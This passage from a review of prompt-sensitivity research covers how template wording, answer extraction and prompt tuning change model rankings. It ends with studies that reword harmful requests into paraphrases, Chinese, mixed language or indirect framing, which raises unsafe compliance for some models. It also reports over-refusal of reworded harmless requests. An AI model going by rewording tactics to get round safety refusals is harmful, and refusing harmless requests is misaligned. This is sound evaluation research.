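Hua and colleagues then let the models write out their answers and had a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each one with the correct answer. The standard deviation of Gemma-2's score across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. For the four open-weight models, the average rho between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same results for all seven models. Matching a response to a known answer is easy, though, and the wording of the judge's instructions may matter more when the judge has to grade harmfulness.

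Rule-based grading can also work well. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the software simplified expressions and checked whether they were mathematically equivalent. The average rho was 0.96 whether grading used these rules or the judge.

Earlier results had already pointed to answer selection. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., February 2024) ranked 11 models on MMLU and then made small changes to the test. Changing the symbols beside the options, the position of the right answer or the scoring method moved models by up to eight places. Changes to the instructions affected the rankings much less. Removing the subject's name, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left Kendall's tau above 0.8.

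A model's preference for certain letters or positions can produce a large interaction between model and prompt. When Alzahrani and colleagues made A the right answer to every question, Llama-2 7B gained 25 points and its chat version lost 16. When B was always right, the base model lost 11 points and the chat version gained 23. Each change moved the two models' scores in opposite directions, without any change in their knowledge of the subject.

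Hua and colleagues changed two things at once by having the models write full answers and having a judge grade them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, changed only where the software reads the probabilities of the answer letters. They gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions about molecules, graphs (networks of connected points) and written music, each in five wordings. In one condition the software took the most probable letter at the start of the response, and in the other it added a line beginning "ANSWER:" and took the most probable letter there.

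Their measure isolates the interaction. For each pair of models, they calculated the difference in accuracy under each wording, then subtracted the smallest difference from the largest. The prompt's main effect cancels, so the result is zero if there is no interaction or noise.

On the graph questions, the answer line reduced the median spread from 25 points to 5. Repeating a full test moved any pair's spread by no more than 2 points, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the reduction. The answer line made almost no difference on molecules and music, so any sensitivity the models had there must have come from something else. With the answer line in place, no model in any subject went from leading another by more than 5 points to trailing it by more than 5.

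*Brittlebench* avoids the problem with the first letter because its models could reason before putting their choice inside an answer tag. But the software reads only the tag, so a change that makes a model omit the tag could look like a loss of knowledge.

Answer extraction appears to have affected some of the results in *Brittlebench*. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, padding lowered the reported scores of Qwen3 32B from 65% to 20% and Llama 3.3 70B from 54% to 49%, turning an 11-point lead for Qwen into a 29-point deficit. But even the scores without padding are suspiciously low. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left GSM8K out of their study because the much smaller Qwen3 8B already scored 95% on it. The *Brittlebench* software probably missed many correct answers, and padding may have made this worse for Qwen.

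The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are a weaker hint that failed answer extraction causes some of the measured loss. In the main results, typos, deleted words and extra spaces each lowered its score by 4.3 to 6.5 points. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions where the software had failed to find an answer, and the average loss was less than 3 points. The two analyses weight the benchmarks differently, so extraction failures may explain only part of the difference between them.

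Other failures in *Brittlebench* clearly came from the models rather than the scoring. On the HumanEval programming problems, models copied damaged words such as "numbe r" into their code, so the programs didn't run. Word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. Because both models fell almost to zero, this is mostly a main effect of the changes rather than a model-by-prompt interaction.

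### Close models and distant models

A high rank correlation can also mean that the models are too far apart to swap ranks. When the judge scored their answers, the four open-weight models in *Flaw or Artifact?* averaged 82.6%, 83.5%, 85.9% and 90.3% on ARC-Challenge. Their standard deviations across templates were about 1 point or less. Only the bottom two, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's Ministral 8B, were close enough to swap easily. If they swapped under three of the 12 templates and nothing else changed, the average rho would be 0.92, the value Hua and colleagues reported.

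Agreement between rankings improved less on their other multiple-choice benchmarks. For the same four models, switching to the judge raised the average rho from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another set of school science questions, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At an average of 0.50, the order of the models still changes a lot from one template to another.

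The headline rho for GPQA is 0.90 because it includes the three commercial models as well as the four open-weight ones. Most of the rise from 0.50 to 0.90 comes from the larger number of models. The formula for rho divides the squared changes in rank by K(K² − 1), which is 60 for four models and 336 for seven. If the commercial models always took the top three places in the same order, rho would rise from 0.50 to 0.91 even though the ranking of the open-weight models would be no more stable for someone choosing between them.

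Hua and colleagues also had three students grade Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, so the variation in these grades can't be explained by how software extracts answers. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 answered 86% of the questions either correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. On GPQA, the figure was only 52%, so its answers to nearly half of those questions changed between right and wrong depending on the template.

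A single deviating template breaks perfect agreement, so that result sounds worse than it is. If every answer had an independent 5% chance of deviating, only 54% of questions would have the same result under all 12 templates. The human check also covers only one model per benchmark, so like the variance shares in *Brittlebench*, it measures whether results change with the template, not whether that effect differs between models.

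Flipped answers can still reorder models with close scores. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so each flipped answer moves a score by about half a point, and the gap between models that flip on different questions will change by a few points from one template to another. This would be the three-way effect rather than a true model-by-prompt interaction, and it would average out over more questions. An average rho of 0.50 on so few questions is compatible with either, and Hua and colleagues did not report the larger question set or repeated runs that could distinguish them.

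Benchmark developers can make rankings steadier by choosing questions that widen the gaps between models' scores. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) did this by removing easy questions from MMLU, adding harder ones and increasing the number of options from four to as many as ten. Across 24 prompts, a model's score typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and at most 11, compared with about 2 points on MMLU-Pro and at most 3.7.

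The gaps between models were also larger on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about 9 points there, compared with about 1 point on MMLU. A prompt that moves scores by 5 points can easily reverse a 1-point lead, but one that moves them by 2 points can't reverse a 9-point lead. Wang and colleagues measured how far each model's score moved but not changes in rank, so their test doesn't separate the main effect from the interaction. Their software picked an option at random whenever it couldn't find an answer, which may account for some of the remaining variation.

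### How much sensitivity is left

The studies give fairly similar estimates of the interaction when the scoring is sensible and the rewording is ordinary. In *Brittlebench*, the interaction for new vocabulary had a standard deviation of about 1 point. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, most models' scores on ARC-Challenge with the judge varied by 0.5 to 1 point across templates. That variation includes the template's main effect, so the interaction is probably no larger.

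Take 1.1 points as the interaction's standard deviation. The gap between two models then has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from one wording to another. A new wording would reverse a true lead of 1.7 points about 14% of the time, but a lead of 5 points only about once in a thousand. The first figure is a real problem for leaderboards, where neighbours are often less than 2 points apart. (The calculation assumes normally distributed effects and leaves out sampling error from the questions.)

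Neither study justifies using 1.1 points everywhere. The open-weight models may be more sensitive to prompt changes on GPQA, and nobody has measured how much of their reordering would remain on a larger test. Unusual formatting can lower scores much more than a paraphrase, as the quotation marks did for Qwen3 8B. An evaluator can reasonably exclude rows of stray quotation marks from the prompts a ranking is meant to cover, but excluding typos and odd spacing is harder to justify if the ranking is supposed to apply to real users.

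The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues are right that log-likelihood scoring can create huge reversals, and older findings that relied on it should be read with caution. But their own GPQA results are the best evidence that, even with better scoring, a single template can't reliably rank models with close scores.

### Which models are less sensitive

The size of the interaction also depends on which models are compared. If neither model's score changes with the wording, the gap between them can't change either.

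*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open-weight models on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The "interactions" in the title are between words in the input, not between models and prompts. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together push a model towards the meaning "beginner", which neither word does alone.

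Qin and colleagues mask different combinations of words in a question and its answer options, then calculate an effect for each combination from the changes in the model's log-odds of giving the right answer. They measured how much the important effects changed between two templates, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2. Values ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B v0.3. Models with lower values tended to give the same answer under different templates more often, although many of the word effects changed even when the answer did not.

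Three traits were associated with lower sensitivity. Instruction-tuned models, which get extra training on examples of instructions and responses, were almost always less sensitive than their base models. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every input, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts. This last difference remained when Qin and colleagues compared models with similar numbers of active parameters. They suggest that a new template may send the same question through different parts of a mixture-of-experts model.

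Putting solved examples in the prompt, which evaluators can choose to do, also reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually provided most of the benefit. This finding is consistent with *Brittlebench*, where rank correlations were higher when prompts included examples.

*Brittlebench* has exceptions to these tendencies. Quotation marks hurt Qwen3 8B more than the smaller Qwen3 4B, and adding solved examples increased the 8B model's loss from 16 points to 27. Among the commercial models, GPT-5 lost 9 points to typos and 5 to paraphrases with new vocabulary, though those paraphrases barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's score. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only slightly, reducing its average loss under three word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

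Differences in sensitivity matter most when an evaluator compares unlike models, such as a small base model and a large instruction-tuned one. The more sensitive model then contributes most of the interaction, and its score depends more on whether the chosen template happens to suit it. Some researchers therefore tune a separate prompt for each model, which measures how well each model can do with its own prompt rather than how the models do on a shared one.

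## Experiments that give each model its own prompt

A prompt tuned for one model can raise that model's score because it is a better prompt in general. If it would have helped every other model just as much, the gain is a main effect of the prompt rather than a model-by-prompt interaction.

To find out, an evaluator can tune one prompt for model A and another for model B, then test both models with both prompts and calculate

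[A with A's prompt − A with B's prompt] + [B with B's prompt − B with A's prompt].

Suppose model A scores 76% with its own prompt and 74% with B's, while model B scores 75% with its own prompt and 73% with A's. Each model does 2 points better with its own prompt, so the total is 4 points. If A's prompt were instead 3 points better for both models, A would do 3 points better with its own prompt and B would do 3 points worse with its own, so the total would be zero.

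The test also needs fresh items, ones that were not used to choose the prompts. A search picks a prompt for model A partly because A happened to do well with it on the items used in the search. If the evaluator scores the prompts on those same items, this luck makes the total positive even when neither prompt suits either model. Most of the studies below either swap prompts between models or use fresh items, but not both.

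### Tuning prompts before ranking the models

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, worked with HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University that usually gives every model the same prompt. They tested six models on seven of its benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and medicine and had between 308 and 1,000 test questions each. They compared five kinds of prompt:

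- HELM's own prompt, with no worked examples and no request for reasoning.
- The same instruction in the layout of DSPy, a software library for building prompts.
- The DSPy layout with a request to reason step by step.
- A prompt from BFRS, an optimizer that runs the model on training questions, keeps its correct answers as worked examples and tries 16 random sets of up to three examples.
- A prompt from MIPROv2, an optimizer that also has a language model write new instructions, and then searches for a good combination of instruction and examples.

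The first three prompts are the same for every model, while BFRS and MIPROv2 search for a separate prompt for each model and never see the test questions. When Aali and colleagues gave each model its best-scoring prompt of the five, the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over all seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Shared step-by-step prompt | Best of the five |
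|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

Most of the gain came from asking the models to reason step by step, rather than from tuning. Giving each model its best prompt raised scores by 6.1 points on average, but the shared step-by-step prompt alone raised them by 5.7. The shared prompt also changed the order of the models on the same five benchmarks. The experiment therefore shows an interaction, but mainly between the models and a request for reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering anyway, gained 1.8 points from the request, while Qwen3 4B gained 11.2.

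In these averages, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points between HELM's prompt and the step-by-step prompt, but only 0.6 among the three prompts that ask for reasoning. The six averages rank in the same order under all five prompts.

The gaps between models changed more on single benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with HELM's prompt and trailed it by 1 point with the step-by-step prompt. Noise could explain the 1-point deficit but not the loss of a 13-point lead. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to almost 8 points ahead.

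In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in rank. They tested five models from 2024, whose names they withheld for confidentiality, on three public benchmarks and five datasets from the software company SAP. Their main optimizer was TextGrad, in which GPT-4o criticises a model's answers and proposes a new instruction. The new instruction replaces the old one only if it scores higher on up to 100 validation items.

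Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after tuning averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets and ranged from −0.40 to 0.95. With five models, a tau of 0.2 means that four of the ten pairs changed order. With a version of MIPRO that also chose worked examples, tau averaged 0.36 on the three public benchmarks.

Many of these pairs had similar scores before tuning. The five models initially scored between 80.7% and 85.0% on 300 GSM8K questions, with a standard error of about 2 points for each score, so a new set of questions could have reordered them without any change of prompt. Four of the SAP datasets had fewer than 100 test items, and one of those had only 56, including the items used to guide the tuning. The paper's table of scores also has identical figures for GSM8K and MMLU in three of its four columns, so readers can't check the MMLU rankings.

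Some changes are too large for chance. On GSM8K, the model labelled D gained 12 points and moved into first place, while model A lost 1 point. But Sadjoli and colleagues give an example of D's improvement that has little to do with mathematics. Their software takes the last whole number in a response as the answer. When asked how many trees a man has left, D correctly calculated 91 but ended its response with "after 10 years", so the software recorded 10. The tuned prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end.

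Model B's score for extracting data from delivery notes rose from 25% to 73%, and the example for that dataset also shows a failure to follow the requested format. More careful scoring would probably have removed part of these gains, as Hua and colleagues found for shared templates.

Neither study tested one model's tuned prompt on another model, so neither can show whether a tuned prompt suits its own model in particular or is better in general.

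### Giving one model's prompt to another

Early results suggested that good prompts were highly specific to the model. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts that varied in grammar and vocabulary and ran each on 500 items per dataset with five models from the LLaMA and OPT families. When they used one model's best prompt on another model, scores for judging whether film reviews were positive dropped by more than 20 points in many cases.

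Part of such a drop may occur simply because the second model is weaker. A cleaner example comes from Leidinger and colleagues, who replaced "may" with "might" in a set of prompts. OPT 30B lost 16 points on one of the film-review datasets, while the score of its instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML 30B, changed by no more than half a point. However, they used log-likelihood scoring, which can exaggerate sensitivity.

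In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tuned a system prompt for each of 11 models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to GPT-4.1. The task was to classify whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Their optimizer, GEPA, uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on the first model's mistakes. It ran for 20 steps, with 20 development questions in each. Every model then answered 400 new test questions under every model's prompt, which gave an 11×11 matrix.

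Prompts tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with the untuned prompt. The gains from tuning would have carried over if the optimizer had found better instructions for every model, but they generally did not. This average leaves out each model's result with its own prompt, which is also required for the formula above.

The tuned prompts also left 90.4% of a model's answers unchanged on average, so about 38 of 400 answers changed. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, accuracy would typically move by about 1.5 points. Chlenski and colleagues stress that giving model A's prompt to model B had a different effect from giving model B's prompt to model A, but for many pairs this difference could be due to chance. The average over all 110 pairs is more reliable, although the pairs are not independent because they share the same questions and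 11 prompts.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and found that prompts often do transfer. The study used 559 chess puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing. It ran six optimizers on eight models, three times each, starting from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move.

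Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from 26.3% to 33.9% with its best optimizer and overtook two models that had started near 32%. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, gained nothing from any optimizer. BootstrapFewShot, one of two optimizers that only add worked examples, raised Flash Lite's score by 6 points and lowered Luna's by more than 8. The other raised Flash Lite's score by 7 points and left Luna's prompt unchanged. BootstrapFewShot takes its examples from each model's own correct answers, so the two models' prompts differed, but opposite changes of this size are hard to explain without an interaction. The new ranking is less certain because Flash Lite finished only 2 points ahead of Luna, which is about one standard error for a single model's score on 559 puzzles.

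Lesort and colleagues then took the highest-scoring prompt from each of seven models and gave it to the other seven models in the study. Of these 49 transfers, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a classifier that picks from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6% with it, above its 16.3% average with the best optimizer run on it directly. This looks like a main effect of the prompt, with some variation in size across models. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite gave that model the largest gain in the study but lowered the scores of five of the other seven, so much of the gain was specific to Flash Lite.

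Lesort and colleagues picked the seven prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles they then used for the transfers. This inflates each prompt's gain on its own model. The inflation can't be large for Flash Lite, because four different optimizers each raised its three-run average by at least 6 points.

Transfer may have worked better in chess because of the starting prompts. The chess prompt was a single sentence, so tuning could add general advice that could help any model, such as looking at checks and captures first. The passage task started with fuller instructions, which left less for tuning to add.

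### Choosing prompts that make a model win

Prompt choice can also decide a ranking when someone picks a prompt from a list without tuning anything. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so software can find texts with similar meanings. Many recent embedding models take a short instruction that describes the task. MTEB, a widely used set of benchmarks for these models, scores them with one prompt per task and lets developers supply their own prompts.

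One study ran six small open-weight models on 11 datasets, with about 40 prompts for each dataset. Each model in turn got its best prompts while the other five got their worst. Every model ranked first when it had its best prompts, including bge-small, which ranked last with the default prompts.

This result shows that someone who controls all the prompts can choose the winner, but it is not evidence of a model-by-prompt interaction. The same result could occur if every prompt had exactly the same effect on all six models. If the best prompt were worth 10 points more than the worst, any model less than 10 points behind the leader would come first when it got the best prompt and the others got the worst.

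Kostiuk and Enevoldsen describe this arrangement as an upper bound, since developers who submit a model to a leaderboard don't control their rivals' prompts. When bge-large got its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. They call selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking" and point out that it need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. Most of the published scores were above the model's median score over the 40 prompts.

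### How often a search finds the same best prompt

Picking the highest of many scores also selects for luck. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good for a model, and the choice of test items moves each prompt's score independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be 3.7 points too high on average. With five prompts the average excess is 2.3 points, and with 40 it is 4.3. This excess disappears when the chosen prompt is tested on new items.

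A developer who tries 20 prompts on a new model and compares its best score with a rival's score from one prompt therefore gives the new model a lead of almost 4 points through luck alone. If both models get 20 prompts, luck inflates both scores and the effect mostly cancels, as long as it is equally large for each model.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often the same prompt ranks first when the benchmark questions change. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, and tested them on three open-weight models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. For each model and benchmark, they ranked the prompts on five random subsets of the questions. They ran the models at temperature zero, so changes in which prompt ranked first came from the choice of questions.

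With 200 questions per subset, the same prompt ranked first on both subsets in a pair 0% to 30% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. The average was 18%, compared with 5% for picking a prompt at random. Each of these percentages is rough because five subsets form only ten pairs. The full rankings were much more consistent. For Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the average Spearman's rho between subsets was 0.91, even though the same prompt ranked first on both only 20% of the time. Bad prompts consistently ranked near the bottom, but the top prompt varied among several good ones.

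Finding different best prompts for two models is therefore weak evidence of an interaction, because repeating the selection for Phi-3-mini alone would usually give a different best prompt too. To establish an interaction, the evaluator has to show that swapping the two models' prompts lowers their scores on new questions.

Optimizers have the same problem, often with fewer questions. Aali and colleagues gave their optimizers at most 100 validation questions, and only 35 for MMLU-Pro. A search this noisy can leave a model with a lower score than no search would. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test questions with the prompt MIPROv2 selected, 12 points below its score with the shared step-by-step prompt.

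Du and colleagues suggest choosing prompts by a cautious estimate instead of the plain average:

average score − z × (standard deviation across subsets) / √(number of subsets).

A larger *z* penalises inconsistent prompts more. With *z* set to 1, they used four subsets to choose a prompt and tested it on the fifth. The rule beat choosing by the average in 6 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, did worse in 4 and tied in 8. Its biggest gain was 8 points, for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with 50 questions, but the overall improvement was small. Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh items removes the inflation in its score but doesn't improve the choice. If the top prompts are almost equal, missing the best one lowers the score very little.

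### Which comparison is fair

Researchers disagree about whether models should be tested with the same prompt. HELM's developers prefer simple, generic prompts because they think models should not need "model-specific incantations" (quoted in Aali et al.). On this view, a model that does well only with special wording has a weakness that its score should reflect.

Sadjoli and colleagues reply that companies normally tune the prompt for whichever model they use. A company that compares models using an untuned prompt may reject the one that would have worked best in its product. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen want benchmarks to use many prompts and report how the scores vary. Leidinger and colleagues also ask for the mean and variance over a large set of prompts, and advise anyone who must use a single prompt to choose it separately for each model on held-out data.

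These proposals can put different models ahead even when there is no noise. Suppose model A averages 80% over all reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, and model B averages 78% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A has the higher average, but if each model gets its best of 20 random prompts, A will score about 82% and B about 84%. If both models get the same random prompt, and prompts affect them independently, A will be ahead about three times out of four.

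These results are all valid, but they measure different things. A model's average score across prompts shows how well it does for someone who doesn't tune the prompt, while its score on its best prompt shows how well it does after tuning. Ranking by best prompts favours models that are sensitive to wording, and the size of the advantage depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries. Testing every model with a single shared prompt shows how they compare on that prompt, and the comparison applies to other prompts only if the model-by-prompt interaction is small.

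A dangerous-capability test should score each model with the prompt that works best for it. Such a test measures what a model could do, such as help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A person with that aim will try many prompts, so a shared prompt that doesn't suit a model would make the model look safer than it is. The error can be large even when the better prompt is obvious. On the medical calculations, Qwen3 4B scored 5% with HELM's prompt and 21% when prompted to reason step by step.

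Even a thorough prompt search can't prove that a model lacks a capability. In the chess study, GEPA had the highest median gain of the six optimizers, but it raised Flash Lite's score by only 0.7 points, while another optimizer raised it by 7.6. An evaluator who used only GEPA would have missed most of that gain. The tuned score, measured on fresh items, is best read as a minimum for what a determined user could get from the model.

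A test of ordinary behaviour measures what a model usually does for people who have not tuned their prompts. For this purpose, it is better to average over realistic prompts, with more weight on common wordings if the evaluator knows how common they are. Tuning the prompt to maximise each model's refusals of harmful requests would measure behaviour that few users ever see. If a product has a fixed system prompt, however, the evaluator should test it with that prompt.

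The average still needs to be reported with a measure of spread. An unsafe compliance rate of 2% could mean that a model complies with 2% of harmful requests under every wording, or with 20% under one wording in ten and none under the rest.

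## Experiments that reword safety requests

People can word the same harmful request in many ways, but a safety benchmark usually contains only one of them. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether that one wording measures a model's safety accurately. They sent five models 370 requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent crime. Each request appeared in five surface forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Each form covers all 370 requests, so it has the same role in the statistical analysis as a prompt template.

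### Five forms of the same request

Zhou and colleagues prepared the rewordings in advance, so every model received identical text. Some earlier studies asked the model under test to reword the requests, so their results mixed the model's skill at rewording with its safety. All five models ran at temperature zero with the same system prompt.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the judge, labelling whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained usable harmful content. Judging errors on Chinese text could create false differences between the forms, so a person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement on unsafe compliance, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text. These values indicate good agreement, although they rest on a single annotator's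 labels.

The table gives the unsafe compliance rates, in percent.

| Form | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 | 5.4 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrase | 7.3 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| Chinese | 13.5 | 6.2 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| Mixed | 7.3 | 4.3 | 15.1 | 6.5 | 19.2 | 10.5 |
| Indirect | 8.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
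| Average | 8.8 | 5.8 | 13.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 10.9 |

The most dangerous form of a request varied by model. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did worst in Chinese, GPT-4o on the paraphrase, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the original for each model and corrected for running 20 tests. Six differences were significant. Five were reductions in unsafe compliance, and the other was an increase for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 responses changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe.

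These tests could easily have missed smaller effects. Each one uses only the requests whose label changed, typically 26 of the 370. With 26 changes, a test reliably detects an effect only if nearly four in five go the same way. Low power is common in this field. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items.

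The interaction depends on how much the effect of the same change differs between models, so the number of significant effects does not measure it. Indirect framing cut DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 6.8% but left GPT-4o-mini's near 8%. Chinese translation raised GPT-4o-mini's rate by 5.9 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.1. These two effects differ by 13 points, about five times the standard error. The translation also reverses the two models' ranking, with GPT-4o-mini safer by 7.3 points in the original English and Gemini 2.5 Pro safer by 5.7 points in Chinese.

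Calculated the same way as for the invented tables, the interaction has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which is large compared with an average rate of 10.9%. Random variation in which requests were chosen accounts for only about a tenth of the variance.

Part of the interaction may still be an artifact of cutting responses short. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied unsafely less often in Chinese, but it also refused less often, with refusals falling from 71% to 59% of requests. The share of its responses that were neither refusals nor usable harmful content rose from about 14% to 34%. Zhou and colleagues cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they acknowledge that this may have removed harmful content from longer answers.

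Indirect framing sometimes softened the request. The judge found that it kept the harmful intent in 82% of cases, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings. This may explain some of DeepSeek-V3's improvement, but GPT-4o-mini received the same softened requests and its rate did not fall.

The interaction's standard deviation is 2.9 points when excluding either Gemini 2.5 Pro or indirect framing, and 2.0 when excluding both. For the original and the paraphrase alone, it is 1.8 points, part of which is chance. Ordinary paraphrasing therefore seems to matter only a little more here than it does for capability questions, where the figure is 1.1 points. Changing the language or the framing matters more than paraphrasing.

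GPT-4o was the safest model under every wording. DeepSeek-V3 was the least safe under the original wording but the second safest under indirect framing. Spearman's rho between the five models' rankings under those two wordings is only 0.3. But four of the five models scored within 2.2 points of each other under indirect framing, so their order there means little.

### Requests that are unsafe in any form

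Zhou and colleagues put most weight on a different measure, the *union*, which is the share of requests to which a model gives usable harmful content under at least one form. Let *u* be 1 if the response to a request under a given form is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The average rate takes the mean of *u* over the forms for each request, while the union takes the maximum:

union = (1/*I*) Σ max(*u* under form 1, …, *u* under form 5),

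where the sum runs over the *I* requests. In percent, the results are:

| Model | Original | Average of five forms | Worst single form | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

The union rate minus the original rate is the share of requests that got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other. It ranges from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These failures don't show up in the rates for single forms. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 15.1% of requests under each of three of the five forms, but they were not all the same requests.

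Rewordings that lost the original request's intent explain little of this. Counting only rewordings the judge considered faithful to the original lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's union from 27.8% to 25.9% and doesn't change the unions of GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.

The union, the share of requests that fail under at least one form, can never be lower than the failure rate for the worst form. It is therefore not surprising that Zhou and colleagues found a union above the worst-form rate for all five models, with confidence intervals for the difference that exclude zero. The size of the increase is more informative because it indicates how much the forms overlap in the requests they affect. If failures under the five forms were independent, the unions would lie between 26% and 58%. The observed unions are lower, so the overlap is considerable.

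Some of that overlap probably comes from the tools, since three of the four rewordings used the same Chinese translation software. A language model wrote the fourth. On average, a single form revealed 53% of a model's union and three forms revealed 85%. Five forms revealed 100% by definition, because the union consists of those five. A sixth form would probably lower all these percentages.

The union measures the worst case, such as what someone could get from a model by trying all five wordings. It is a poor guide to how a model responds to a typical wording, and it can rank models differently than the average does. Gemini 2.5 Pro is safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on average, but it has the highest union of the five models. The paper's title is also true only of the union. The average unsafe compliance rate was 12.4% for the original requests and 10.5% for the four rewordings,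 so the original wording made the models look slightly less safe than a typical rewording did.

Nor does a large union prove that there is a model-by-prompt interaction, for the same reason that the flipped answers in *Brittlebench* do not.

To see whether rewording weakens safety in particular, Zhou and colleagues also reworded 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Models answered between 6% (both GPT models) and 18% (DeepSeek-V3) of these requests in the original wording but refused at least one reworded version. Rewording therefore seems to make refusals less predictable for both harmful and harmless requests. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of requests cover different topics and the harmless set has no separate noise floor. Still, models can rank differently on the two kinds of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the fewest new unsafe answers of the five models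 but the second most new over-refusals.

### Rewording compared with repeating the same wording

Testing each request in five forms gives a model five chances to fail, so some of the new failures could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by sending the original wording of every request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The wording of the responses varied (98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed), but none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, a rate of 0% with a 95% confidence interval up to 1.0%. Rewording had produced new failures on 9.2% of requests for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

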